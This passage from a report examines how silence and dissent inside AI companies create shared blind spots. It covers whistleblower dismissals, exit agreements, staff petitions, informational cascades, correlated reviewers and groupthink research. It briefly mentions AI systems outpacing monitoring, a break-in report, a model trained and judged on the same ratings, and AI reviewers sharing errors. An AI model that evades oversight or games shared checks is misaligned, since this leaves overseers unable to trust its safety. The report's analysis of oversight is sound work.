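Fear of talking to outsiders would weaken the audits that both sides say they want. In September Altman pledged to give evaluators the sort of access employees have. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the assessors have no access to the company's internal messaging and can talk only to certain people. The three fired researchers see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.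 Anthropic, by comparison, has told its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the design of its models. With a list like that, Balesni would at least have known what information was off limits.

In a letter of 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. They also complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring. The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which does not quite fit the researchers' own account, since they say they were doing authorised work with organisations OpenAI had chosen to deal with and had disclosed no secrets. The lawmakers asked for answers by 13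 November, but no public reply has come to light, nor has any lawsuit by the researchers.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its internal culture put growth and speed ahead of safety, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case may make internal documents public, though it is not about the dismissals.

### Earlier disputes at Google and OpenAI

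Google and Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, still disagree about whether it fired her. By late 2020 she had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and criticised an email she had sent to colleagues. She says she had not resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet Google's standard for publication.

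Gebru asked for a reasoned answer, so the dispute was about both the paper and how Google handled her objection. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has noted that Google often presented dismissals of staff with ethical or scientific objections as security or academic matters.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems, in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, citing a report in The Information, reported that he was fired for allegedly leaking information. In a later interview, which thezvi discussed in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo calling the company's security inadequate, shared it with members of the board and received a warning from the personnel department. He said the supposed leak was a document about safety planning that he had sent to outside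 researchers for comments, after checking it for sensitive material. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

Aschenbrenner's case resembles those of Korbak and Balesni, because staff who want an expert opinion on a safety problem often have to describe it to an outsider. An honest consultation and a leak can involve the same document and the same recipient. Without clear rules agreed beforehand, a manager who wants to get rid of a critic can call a consultation a leak, and an employee who was careless with secrets can claim to have been seeking expert advice.

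### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI could also use money to keep departing critics quiet. Its exit papers contained a non-disparagement clause that barred employees from ever criticising the company, and the papers also forbade them to reveal that the clause existed. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that, for some, was most of what they owned.

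Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused the condition when he left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). He said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After journalists reported the terms in May, Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company removed the threat from its exit papers and told most former employees that it would not enforce the clause.

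Altman may well have been right that OpenAI never carried out its threat, but the threat could still have pressured employees to sign, because they had no way to know the company would never act on it. The clause also kept outsiders from telling apart someone who left in protest and signed from someone who left content.

Kokotajlo also described pressure on people who stayed. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. This kind of pressure can silence staff without an exit agreement, so withdrawing such agreements does not end it.

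On 4 June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. VentureBeat reprinted it in full. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to the following:

- Drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and never use a person's earned pay to punish such criticism.
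- Set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- Let current and former staff voice concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Refrain from retaliating against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last commitment would be hard for a company to accept, because each employee would have to judge alone whether the other routes had failed. But the signatories said that once a company had a good anonymous process, staff should use it before going public. The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 deny making any confidential information public. If that is true, they would not have needed this protection.

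Companies other than OpenAI also had such clauses. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, the Future of Life Institute reported. Meta, by contrast, obtained an order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, who had written a book about the company. A British MP said in 2025 that she faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke the order. Meta says in its defence that she signed the agreement voluntarily.

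### Resignation

Some persistent objectors leave because they can no longer get the resources they need for their work. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Transformer reported that when he resigned in May 2024, he said he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for quite some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's total. OpenAI then closed the team and said it was spreading the work across its other research.

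Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern in technology companies. Executives lose interest in a team that studies harms and gradually cut its funding. Some of its members speak out, and the company then abolishes the team and declares its work everyone's responsibility. Because a company can do all this without punishing anyone, a ban on retaliation would not prevent it.

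Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted much more attention, although he was a fairly junior researcher. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had shaken him, and he told an interviewer that his worry had built up gradually and "eventually it kind of snapped". He objected to the speed of the whole industry, and the reasons he gave did not depend on any single warning that Anthropic had ignored.

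His colleagues were not surprised. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote, according to a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times. "That's a good thing." The remark only makes sense if staff had already told one another about their worries, perhaps many times, and knew that others in the chat agreed.

It is less clear how many employees this applies to. Staff who join a group chat about the dangers of AI are likely to be more worried than those who don't. Still, similar conversations took place at OpenAI, Meta and Google, and the reporters spoke to a dozen employees across the companies.

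Executives also knew about the worry. The day before Coxon resigned, Pachocki publicly warned that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it, CNN reported. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told The New York Times that he expected something to go wrong with somebody's AI system. Coxon's resignation therefore added little new information, but it made it easier for others to say the same thing under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who is much more senior at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. (CNN reported that he put the chance over the next decade at under 10%, while The Irish Times reported over 10%.) Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind posted their own worries within days.

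On the Saturday after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman quickly agreed. Coxon probably hastened this, but it is hard to say by how much. Pressure had been building since the July break-in, and Amodei may have started writing the 3,800-word essay before Coxon left.

### Petitions and staff groups

In July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help slow AI development so that safety work could keep up. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Wang, who coined the term "pacing" in this sense, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at the leading developers. If she was right, at least nine in ten did not sign. They may have disagreed, been afraid or never got round to it.

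Former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced another effort in September, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help workers act together to hold a company to its safety commitments. She encouraged people who were thinking of leaving to also consider how they could use their leverage by staying.

Staff who keep objecting have leverage mainly because they are hard to replace. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit talented people. He thinks loud objections have achieved a lot with modest effort.

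The strongest demonstration of this leverage came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Altman. 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and he returned within days. Transformer found that Kokotajlo, Leike and Aschenbrenner appear not to have signed, though Leike did call on the board to resign. All three had left by the following May, though this does not show that refusing to sign harmed them. Someone who disagrees with both the leadership and nearly all of their colleagues cannot expect much protection from collective action.

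The 2026 petition has had a weaker effect so far. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, which leaves the decision partly to them. He also told reporters that spending more on safety would let OpenAI keep improving its models "a lot". Both OpenAI and Anthropic plan to sell shares to the public within a year, and both fear that agreeing with each other to slow down would break competition law.

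Staff at AI developers do speak openly about AI risk. Hundreds signed a public letter, and some said publicly, under their own names, that their employer's products might kill everyone. But it is easier to speak about the danger of AI in general than about a particular test. A petition reveals no secrets, and each person who signs it does so alongside hundreds of colleagues. An engineer who thinks a biological weapons test allowed too few attempts has to name the test, contradict the colleague who ran it and perhaps show the results to an outside expert. Korbak and Balesni spoke freely in public about AI risk for months, but by their own accounts OpenAI faulted them for their private conversations with outsiders.

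## How can silence inside a company become a shared blind spot?

If the engineer who doubts the biological weapons test says nothing, the flaw is not yet a shared blind spot, because she still knows about it. It becomes one if she later decides she must have been wrong, or if she leaves and her replacement never thinks to ask how many attempts the model had. A company can also have a shared blind spot without any silence if all its staff rely on the same data or tools.

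Economists and psychologists have described several ways silence inside a company can become a shared blind spot. None of them requires the close-knit group in Janis's account of groupthink, and most can happen even where nobody fears punishment.

### Doubts that everybody hides

Suppose ten people attend the meeting that reviews the test, and eight of them privately think one attempt per question is too few. Each of the eight knows that their own silence hides a doubt, but takes everyone else's silence for agreement. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Pluralistic ignorance*, a history of the idea, traces it to the social psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s and defines it as holding an opinion while wrongly believing that others hold the opposite one.

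Company boards seem prone to this kind of blind spot. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, argued that when a company is doing badly, its outside directors tend to underestimate how many fellow directors share their worries about its strategy. This makes them less likely to speak, so the company persists with the strategy. They surveyed outside directors of more than 200 midsized public companies, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, and found that directors tended to keep their doubts to themselves when the rest of the board was quiet. A survey cannot easily show that the misjudgement caused the silence. Still, the finding is notable because outside directors are there to give an independent view and don't depend on the chief executive for their main income in the way an engineer does.

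Some people go further and misstate their views, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the definition from his book *Private Truths, Public Lies*: "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". This differs from pluralistic ignorance, which is a mistake about other people's opinions, but each can cause the other. If the engineer tells the meeting that she is happy with the test, her colleagues have one more reason to think they are alone in doubting it.

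Small differences in courage can then have large effects. Suppose ten engineers all doubt the test but differ in how many others must object before they will. One will object alone, another once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to an engineer who waits for nine. The first objection sets off all the others, and the safety committee hears from ten people. Now suppose the engineer who needed one ally becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two. Nobody follows the first objector, and the committee hears from a single person who seems out of step with the team. The ten engineers hold the same private opinions in both cases.

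In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used similar reasoning to explain why some revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size can bring down a government that had looked unshakeable. Afterwards the collapse seems inevitable because it exposes the hidden conflicts. Something similar could happen at a company after an accident, when colleagues find out how many of them had doubted the same test.

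So far the doubts still exist, and a good anonymous survey might find them. But people who hide an opinion convincingly usually have to hide their reasons too, which Kuran called knowledge falsification. If the engineer has rerun the test with 20 attempts and got a worrying score, she can hardly show it to her colleagues and also claim to be satisfied, so they lose the evidence as well as her opinion. Over time the doubt may die out. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's argument, describes how "unthinkable" thoughts can eventually become "unthought". An engineer who joins after three years in which nobody has criticised single-attempt testing will probably learn it as the normal way to test a model, and the unspoken doubt will have become a shared blind spot.

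Kuran had in mind cases such as communist Eastern Europe, where open dissent could ruin a person's life, so his argument may apply less strongly to well-paid engineers. Staff at AI developers also have ways to find out what their colleagues think. The July 2026 petition showed them how many others wanted slower development, though not who else doubted a particular test.

### How a team can follow its first two speakers

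People may also keep quiet because they have good reason to think that their colleagues are right. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) argued that when people decide one after another and each can see the earlier decisions, at some point it becomes rational to follow the others whatever one's own information suggests. An informational cascade then begins. In one of their examples, a referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper has reason to think worse of it, even if she liked it.

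Suppose the members of a review team must say in turn whether a new AI model is safe to release. Before any checks, the model seems equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each member has privately run a separate check that is right 70% of the time, and announces only a verdict. The model is actually dangerous.

Ana speaks first, with only her own check to go on. There is a 30% chance that it wrongly indicates safety and she says "safe". Ben's check has the same chance of being wrong, and if it is, he agrees with her. Chloe's check correctly indicates danger, but she can work out that Ana's and Ben's both indicated safety. Two checks outweigh one, so she says "safe" as well. Dev knows that Chloe would have said this whatever her check showed, so he learns nothing from her verdict. He and everyone after him face the same choice she did.

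If Ben's check contradicts Ana's, he has one piece of evidence on each side. Assume that anyone in this position follows their own check. Ben then disagrees with Ana, their verdicts cancel out, and Chloe is in the position of a first speaker. For each pair of people who begin level, there are three possible results:

- Both are right, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the team settles on the right answer.
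- Both are wrong, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the team settles on the wrong answer.
- They disagree, with probability 0.42, and the next pair begins level again.

A large team will almost certainly settle on one answer. The probability that this answer is wrong is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%. If a person with balanced evidence tosses a coin, as in the original paper, the probability rises to about 25%, because the toss hides half of the disagreements.

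An error rate of 16% is better than Ana's 30% alone, but it is poor for a large team. If 15 people voted in secret and the majority won, they would err only about 5% of the time. A team of 15 that speaks in turn does about as well as five people voting in secret, who would also err about 16% of the time.

When Ana and Ben lead such a team to the wrong conclusion, on average nine of the other thirteen members have a check that indicates danger. A manager sees 15 people in agreement, but only two of their checks influenced the result. The nine can stay silent about their results without being afraid, and some may not think of themselves as having a doubt, because they have reasonably concluded that their own check was wrong. Promising them protection from retaliation would do nothing to get them to share their results.

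Having everyone write down a verdict before hearing anyone else's would help more. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly suggest that patients who want a second medical opinion keep the first opinion from the second doctor. If the best-informed person speaks first, everyone else may follow without sharing their own information, so it can be better for that person to speak last. Reviewers could also report what their checks showed, rather than only a verdict. The team might still start out wrong, but contrary results would keep adding up until they changed its mind.

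A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can break it. According to the same paper, one public result can be enough to make people consult their own information again, even if that result is slightly less reliable than one person's private check. In a line of 1,000 people whose private checks are right 75% of the time, the paper finds that they end up in the correct cascade 81% of the time with no public information, and 98% of the time if an average of ten public results come out along the way. A company might therefore gain more from publishing one rerun of a disputed test to all its staff than from asking ten more people to endorse the original. But a vague result that comes out before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because people rely on it and their decisions then reveal less of what they knew themselves.

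Unlike a cascade, agreement produced by fear tends to become harder to break as more people join in. A team that changes its mind as soon as someone circulates a modest new result was probably in a cascade, but fear is a more likely explanation if everyone reads the result and still says nothing.

Real review meetings are less rigid than this calculation, since people argue, give reasons and can speak twice. The paper's real-life examples are suggestive but don't settle how common cascades are. For example, surgeons routinely removed children's tonsils for decades without controlled studies supporting it. In 1938 some English regions had half the national rate and others had three times that rate, and only differences in medical opinion seemed to explain the variation. Doctors may have copied their neighbours, but they may also have trained under the same teachers. Laboratory experiments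 on how groups pool information are a more direct test.

### The critics who leave

A company can also lose a doubt when the person who holds it leaves. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Complaining takes time and effort and may not work, while leaving is often easy. Loyalty keeps some people in place long enough to complain.

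Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality, and would make the best critics, are also likely to leave first. He had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway performed badly despite competition from lorries. He thought the competition had helped to keep the railway bad, because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and the government covered the lost revenue.

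AI researchers are in a similar position to those customers, since a good one can find another job quickly. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people in a department doubt its testing methods. Each year 30% of the doubters leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. People who distrust the company seldom apply to join it, so only one in ten of the replacements is a doubter. After three years the department has about ten doubters, although nobody has changed their mind or been punished. These figures are invented, but the share of critics will fall at any company where they leave faster than others and most recruits are supporters.

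An executive who surveyed the department before and after would find that confidence in its tests had risen, and she might conclude that the tests had improved. Exit interviews would give her a better idea of what had happened, if departing employees felt free to answer honestly. OpenAI's old exit agreements, which banned criticism of the company, made that less likely.

A resignation can amplify a warning, as Coxon's from Anthropic did. But someone who resigns over the number of attempts in a test can rarely explain the problem in public without revealing confidential information, so her objection is likely to go unheard after she leaves. How much this harms the company depends on whether she was right and whether anyone who stayed could have noticed the same flaw.

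### Why twenty reviewers may be worth three

Even if every critic stays and speaks freely, a company may learn less from them than it expects. Suppose 20 reviewers each estimate how much a new model would help a beginner make a biological weapon. Part of the error in each estimate is the reviewer's own, such as a slip in a calculation, and part comes from something they all share, such as the results of a test that allowed one attempt per question. Averaging the estimates cancels out many of the individual errors but leaves the shared error.

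Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, all the estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation, r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then n estimates are worth as much as this number of independent estimates:

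n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to be from the true value. If each estimate has an error variance of v, the average of m independent estimates has a variance of v/m, and the average of n correlated estimates has a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting these two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

Twenty reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3) = 20/6.7, or about three independent reviewers. Recruiting more people of the same kind hardly helps. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) deals with how much one additional correlated expert contributes, and here a twenty-first reviewer would raise the equivalent number from 2.99 to 3.00. No number of additional reviewers could raise it above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Twenty reviewers with a correlation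 of 0.1 would be equivalent to about seven independent ones, and even five fully independent reviewers would be more useful than the original 20.

Reviewers' errors may be correlated because they trained together or use the same software. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied experts whose opinions depend on one another because they share information. Twenty reviewers who have all read the same summary of a single test are in this position. AI systems that review each other's work can have the same problem if they come from the same model.

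Checks, like people, can share a weakness. For example, OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train GPT-4o and to judge it, and one Anthropic setting switched off both the biological weapons filters and their log.

The formula applies only to averages of numerical estimates, and a yes-or-no vote needs a different calculation. The formula also needs a value for r, which a company cannot infer from how often its reviewers agree, because reviewers who are all correct also agree. To estimate r, the company would have to compare past judgements with what turned out to be true, and it will have few such cases for rare disasters.

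### Separating silence from blindness

A simple calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how much a company might gain by getting its staff to speak up, and how much by getting them to see more. The calculation is original to this report.

Suppose a safety test has a serious flaw. With probability c, the flaw is a shared blind spot, invisible to everyone in the company. Otherwise, each of n people notices it with probability q, and anyone who notices it speaks with probability s. Each person then gives a warning with probability qs, so the probability that all n people fail to give one is (1 − qs)ⁿ. The overall probability that no warning comes is:

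c + (1 − c)(1 − qs)ⁿ

The table assumes that there are ten people and that each has a 50% chance of noticing a visible flaw.

| Chance that someone who notices will speak (s) | No warning, if 10% of flaws are invisible (c = 0.1) | No warning, if 5% are invisible (c = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 62% |
| 50% | 15% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 5% |

A dissent channel can make staff who notice a flaw more likely to report it. If that likelihood rises from 10% to 50%, the chance that a flaw goes unreported falls from 64% to 15%. But even if everyone speaks up, the 10% of flaws that nobody can see remain, and only different people, data or methods can reduce that share. At a company whose staff are mostly silent, halving that share without addressing the silence would lower the chance that a flaw goes unreported only from 64% to 62%. If staff already speak freely, halving it halves the number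 of unreported flaws.

The same numbers show how an executive can misread silence. Suppose that half of all tests have a serious flaw, c is 10%, and nobody ever gives a false warning. If everyone who notices a flaw speaks, a test that draws no objections has about a 9% chance of being flawed. If only one in ten of those who notice speaks, the chance is 39%. An executive who wrongly believes that her staff are frank will feel much safer than she should, and she can't tell from the silence alone whether they are frank.

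The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to notice a visible flaw, that they notice it independently, and that one warning is enough. One warning may not be enough, because some never reach the decision-maker. Suppose half of those who notice a flaw speak, but only one in five of their warnings gets through. The chance that no warning arrives is then 64% again, the same as if only one in ten had spoken and every warning had got through. The chance would be even higher if all the warnings had to pass through one manager, who could stop them all for the same reason.

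The most doubtful assumption is that each person decides independently whether to speak. Colleagues watch one another, and a single dismissal can frighten a whole department. Suppose that in half of cases everyone who notices a flaw speaks, and in the other half nobody does. People who notice a flaw still speak 50% of the time on average, and a staff survey might show the same willingness as before. But the chance of no warning is 55%, compared with 15% when people decide independently. A company with this problem would gain less from encouraging individuals than from having at least one person, perhaps outside the department, whose willingness to speak does not depend on the mood there.

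The calculation also treats s, q and c as fixed and separate, but they may not stay that way. If staff stay silent for years, those who could have spotted the flaw may leave or stop thinking about it. Suppose this lowers the chance that any one person notices from 50% to 25%. Even if people who notice speak up half the time, independently of one another, the chance of no warning rises from 15% to 34%. A channel opened at that stage will only bring out doubts that someone still has.

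## Do groups decide better when a member disagrees?

In experiments, groups often decide better when a member disagrees, sometimes even when that member is wrong. The evidence is much weaker for Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, the most famous account of how agreement leads groups into mistakes.

### Janis and the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had let the plan go ahead with little open argument, though some had doubts. The historian Arthur Schlesinger opposed it in writing but said little in the meetings, and the president's brother Robert told him to stop pressing the point. Janis, a psychologist at Yale, used the term "mindguard" for someone who shields a leader from unwelcome opinions in this way.

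Janis published his theory of groupthink in a book in 1972 and revised it in 1982. He thought the most important condition was cohesion, the members' attachment to one another and to the group. His revised list also included isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favoured solution, the lack of a methodical way to decide, members with similar beliefs, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem, for instance after a recent failure.

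Janis argued that under these conditions members seek agreement too eagerly, which produces eight symptoms. They believe that they cannot fail and that their cause is moral, explain away warnings, and stereotype their opponents. They censor themselves, put pressure on dissenters and take silence for unanimity, and some act as "mindguards", who shield the group from information that challenges its view. The group then considers too few options and objectives, searches poorly for information and favours information that suits its plan. It fails to examine the plan's risks, reconsider options it has rejected or prepare for things to go wrong.

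Kennedy and many of the same advisers handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 well, and Janis used them as an example of a group that avoided groupthink. The comparison fits poorly with his emphasis on cohesion, because the advisers were presumably at least as close in 1962 as in 1961.

### Which parts of the theory survived

In *Assessing political group dynamics*, Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992) ran the most ambitious test on historical cases. For each of ten decisions, they used published accounts to rank a standard set of statements from most to least typical of how the group had behaved. They then compared the rankings with the patterns expected from groupthink and from careful decision-making. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a research review by Esser (1998), reports that the results matched Janis's verdict on all seven of his main cases, five of groupthink and two of careful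 decision-making.

Janis had suspected groupthink in two of the other cases, President Carter's decision to try to rescue the American hostages in Iran in 1980 and an earlier decision to rescue the crew of a ship seized by Cambodian forces, but Tetlock and colleagues found it in neither. The Iran mission failed and eight servicemen died, so a group can apparently deliberate fairly carefully and still end in disaster. An earlier, more casual study had found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the Iran decision. Someone who knows how a decision turned out can probably find symptoms in almost any record of it.

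Esser also reviewed eleven laboratory studies. Each tested only some of Janis's conditions, usually on small groups solving an invented problem. The table compares their results with those from historical cases.

| Condition for groupthink | Historical cases | Laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak link | Little or no support |
| A leader who pushes a solution | Among the best predictors | Four studies gave support, one had mixed results |
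| No methodical procedure | Strong link, when combined with other faults in how the group was organised | Three of four studies gave support |
| Isolation from outsiders | Among the best predictors | One study, with mixed results |
| Members with similar beliefs | Among the best predictors | Not tested |
| Stress from outside | Weak link | Mixed results |

The evidence was weakest for cohesion. Three of the experiments even found that members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, perhaps because people find it easier to contradict someone who likes them. A meta-analysis that pooled nine studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, though its data gave slight evidence that cohesion may do harm in large groups held together by personal liking rather than commitment to the task.

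The experiments may not have created the kind of cohesion Janis had in mind. In some, researchers told strangers that their personalities were compatible, which is a poor substitute for years of working together. Shared group identity may matter more than friendship. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, in which students conformed more to a majority from their own group than to one from another group.

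The evidence about leaders is stronger. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, groups whose leader announced a preferred solution early discussed fewer alternatives than groups with a more open leader, and they tended to accept the leader's solution. Yet their members privately agreed with the solution less than members of the other groups did, which suggests that some kept their doubts to themselves. A manager who opens a safety review by saying that the model looks ready for release could produce the same result without threatening anyone.

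A group's procedures also affect its decisions. One experiment found that groups made worse decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough, which is a reason to be wary of safety committees that insist on consensus. In another, people played prison administrators dealing with a riot. Those who had been told they would answer for the decision found it harder to agree and took fewer risks. A follow-up found a similar effect in groups of men but not in groups of women.

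Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, judged the theory more harshly. They counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years, and none supported the full chain from conditions to symptoms to bad decisions. Few experiments had produced the bad decisions the theory predicts. Turner and Pratkanis found it ironic that so many textbooks uncritically reported groupthink as fact, since the theory is about uncritical agreement.

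The two reviews differ on what some of the same experiments show. Turner and Pratkanis cited a 1984 study, which Esser had co-written, as finding no harm to decisions. Esser pointed to a second analysis in that study, which sorted groups by how cohesive their members said they were. In it, highly cohesive groups without a proper procedure disagreed least and made the worst decisions. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers ran the second analysis only after their planned comparison had found no effect.

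In a 2005 review, the psychologist Robert Baron argued that Janis was right about many of the symptoms of groupthink but wrong about the conditions they require. In his view, people censor themselves and drift towards agreement even in ordinary groups, without close ties or a crisis. If Baron is right, a company cannot assume it is safe from groupthink because its staff are not especially close. Finding groupthink after a disaster would also explain less than it seems to, since a committee whose decision turned out well might have shown much the same symptoms.

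In another reanalysis, from 1989, Clark McCauley asked whether the members of Janis's groups had been convinced or had only gone along in public. He found that people went along despite private doubts at the Bay of Pigs and in the escalation of the Vietnam War. In four other cases, including Pearl Harbor and Watergate, he thought the members believed what they said. A safe channel for dissent might have helped Kennedy's advisers voice their doubts, but it would have done little in groups whose members had no objections.

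### What one ally changes

Historical records seldom show what people privately thought. The psychologist Solomon Asch avoided this problem by asking a question so easy that he knew what people would think. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how seven to nine male students in a classroom said aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. All but one were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer before the real subject, seated near the end, answered.

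People make mistakes on Asch's line-matching task less than 1% of the time when nobody is misleading them. Under pressure from the group, his 123 subjects gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, and some went along nearly every time.

Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but a majority of 15 had no more effect than a majority of three. Whether the majority was unanimous mattered far more than its size. When one other person gave correct answers, subjects erred only a quarter as often as when they faced the majority alone.

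Asch then tested whether the ally had to be right by having one person choose a line even further from the correct length than the majority's. The subjects' errors fell to 9%, about as low as with a truthful partner. When the dissenter's answer was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority's, errors fell by only about a third, and many subjects seem to have settled for the dissenter's answer as a compromise.

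So the engineer who doubts the biological weapons test might not need a colleague who shares her worry about the number of attempts. A colleague who thought the questions were too hard, or even that the test was unnecessary, could make it easier for her to speak up by showing that the team was not unanimous.

Losing an ally undid much of the benefit of having one. In one version, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, and the subjects began to err about as often as those who had never had a partner. When he instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. A critic who publicly changes sides may therefore discourage colleagues from dissenting more than one who resigns, although six rounds of judging lines are weak evidence for this.

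When Asch interviewed participants afterwards, he found that they had conformed for different reasons. Some quickly decided that they were wrong. Some did not want to spoil his results, and others took the disagreement as a sign of a personal defect that they felt they had to hide. Many suspected that the rest were copying the first speaker, as happens in an informational cascade, but went along anyway.

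The basic result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (*The power of social influence*, 2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus. Each faced five actors, and those who earned nothing for a correct answer gave the wrong one 33% of the time. Paying one Swiss franc per correct answer reduced this to 25%. They cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications that found an average of 25%. They did not test the effect of an ally.

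They also asked five political questions with no correct answer. When the actors said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of the subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the actors said they should not. Across the five questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. Measures of intelligence and self-esteem only weakly predicted who would conform, so a company probably cannot prevent conformity just by hiring clever, confident people.

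Rewarding people for accuracy may not always make them more independent. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which 90 people identified suspects after hearing two actors give wrong answers. A chance to win $20 for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The second result would be worrying for AI developers, whose safety decisions are both important and hard. But the groups were small, and later studies of payment had conflicting results.

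Unlike Asch's subjects, people in a real meeting can also argue. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, had people discuss a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. In the discussion group, 38% changed their minds, compared with 8% of those who only read information against their view. The study had just 58 participants, so the exact figures are unreliable, and some of those who changed their minds may have been responding to a good argument rather than to social pressure.

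### When each person knows part of the answer

Asch's subjects could all see the right answer, but in a company the evidence is often spread among people who each know too little to see that anything is wrong. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which the best choice becomes clear only if group members combine facts that each of them alone knows.

Suppose three reviewers must choose between two filters that block dangerous biology questions. Filter A has three advantages, which all the reviewers know about. Filter B has six, but each reviewer knows about only two, with no overlap. If every advantage counts equally, each reviewer alone prefers A, three to two, but if they pooled what they know, they would prefer B, six to three.

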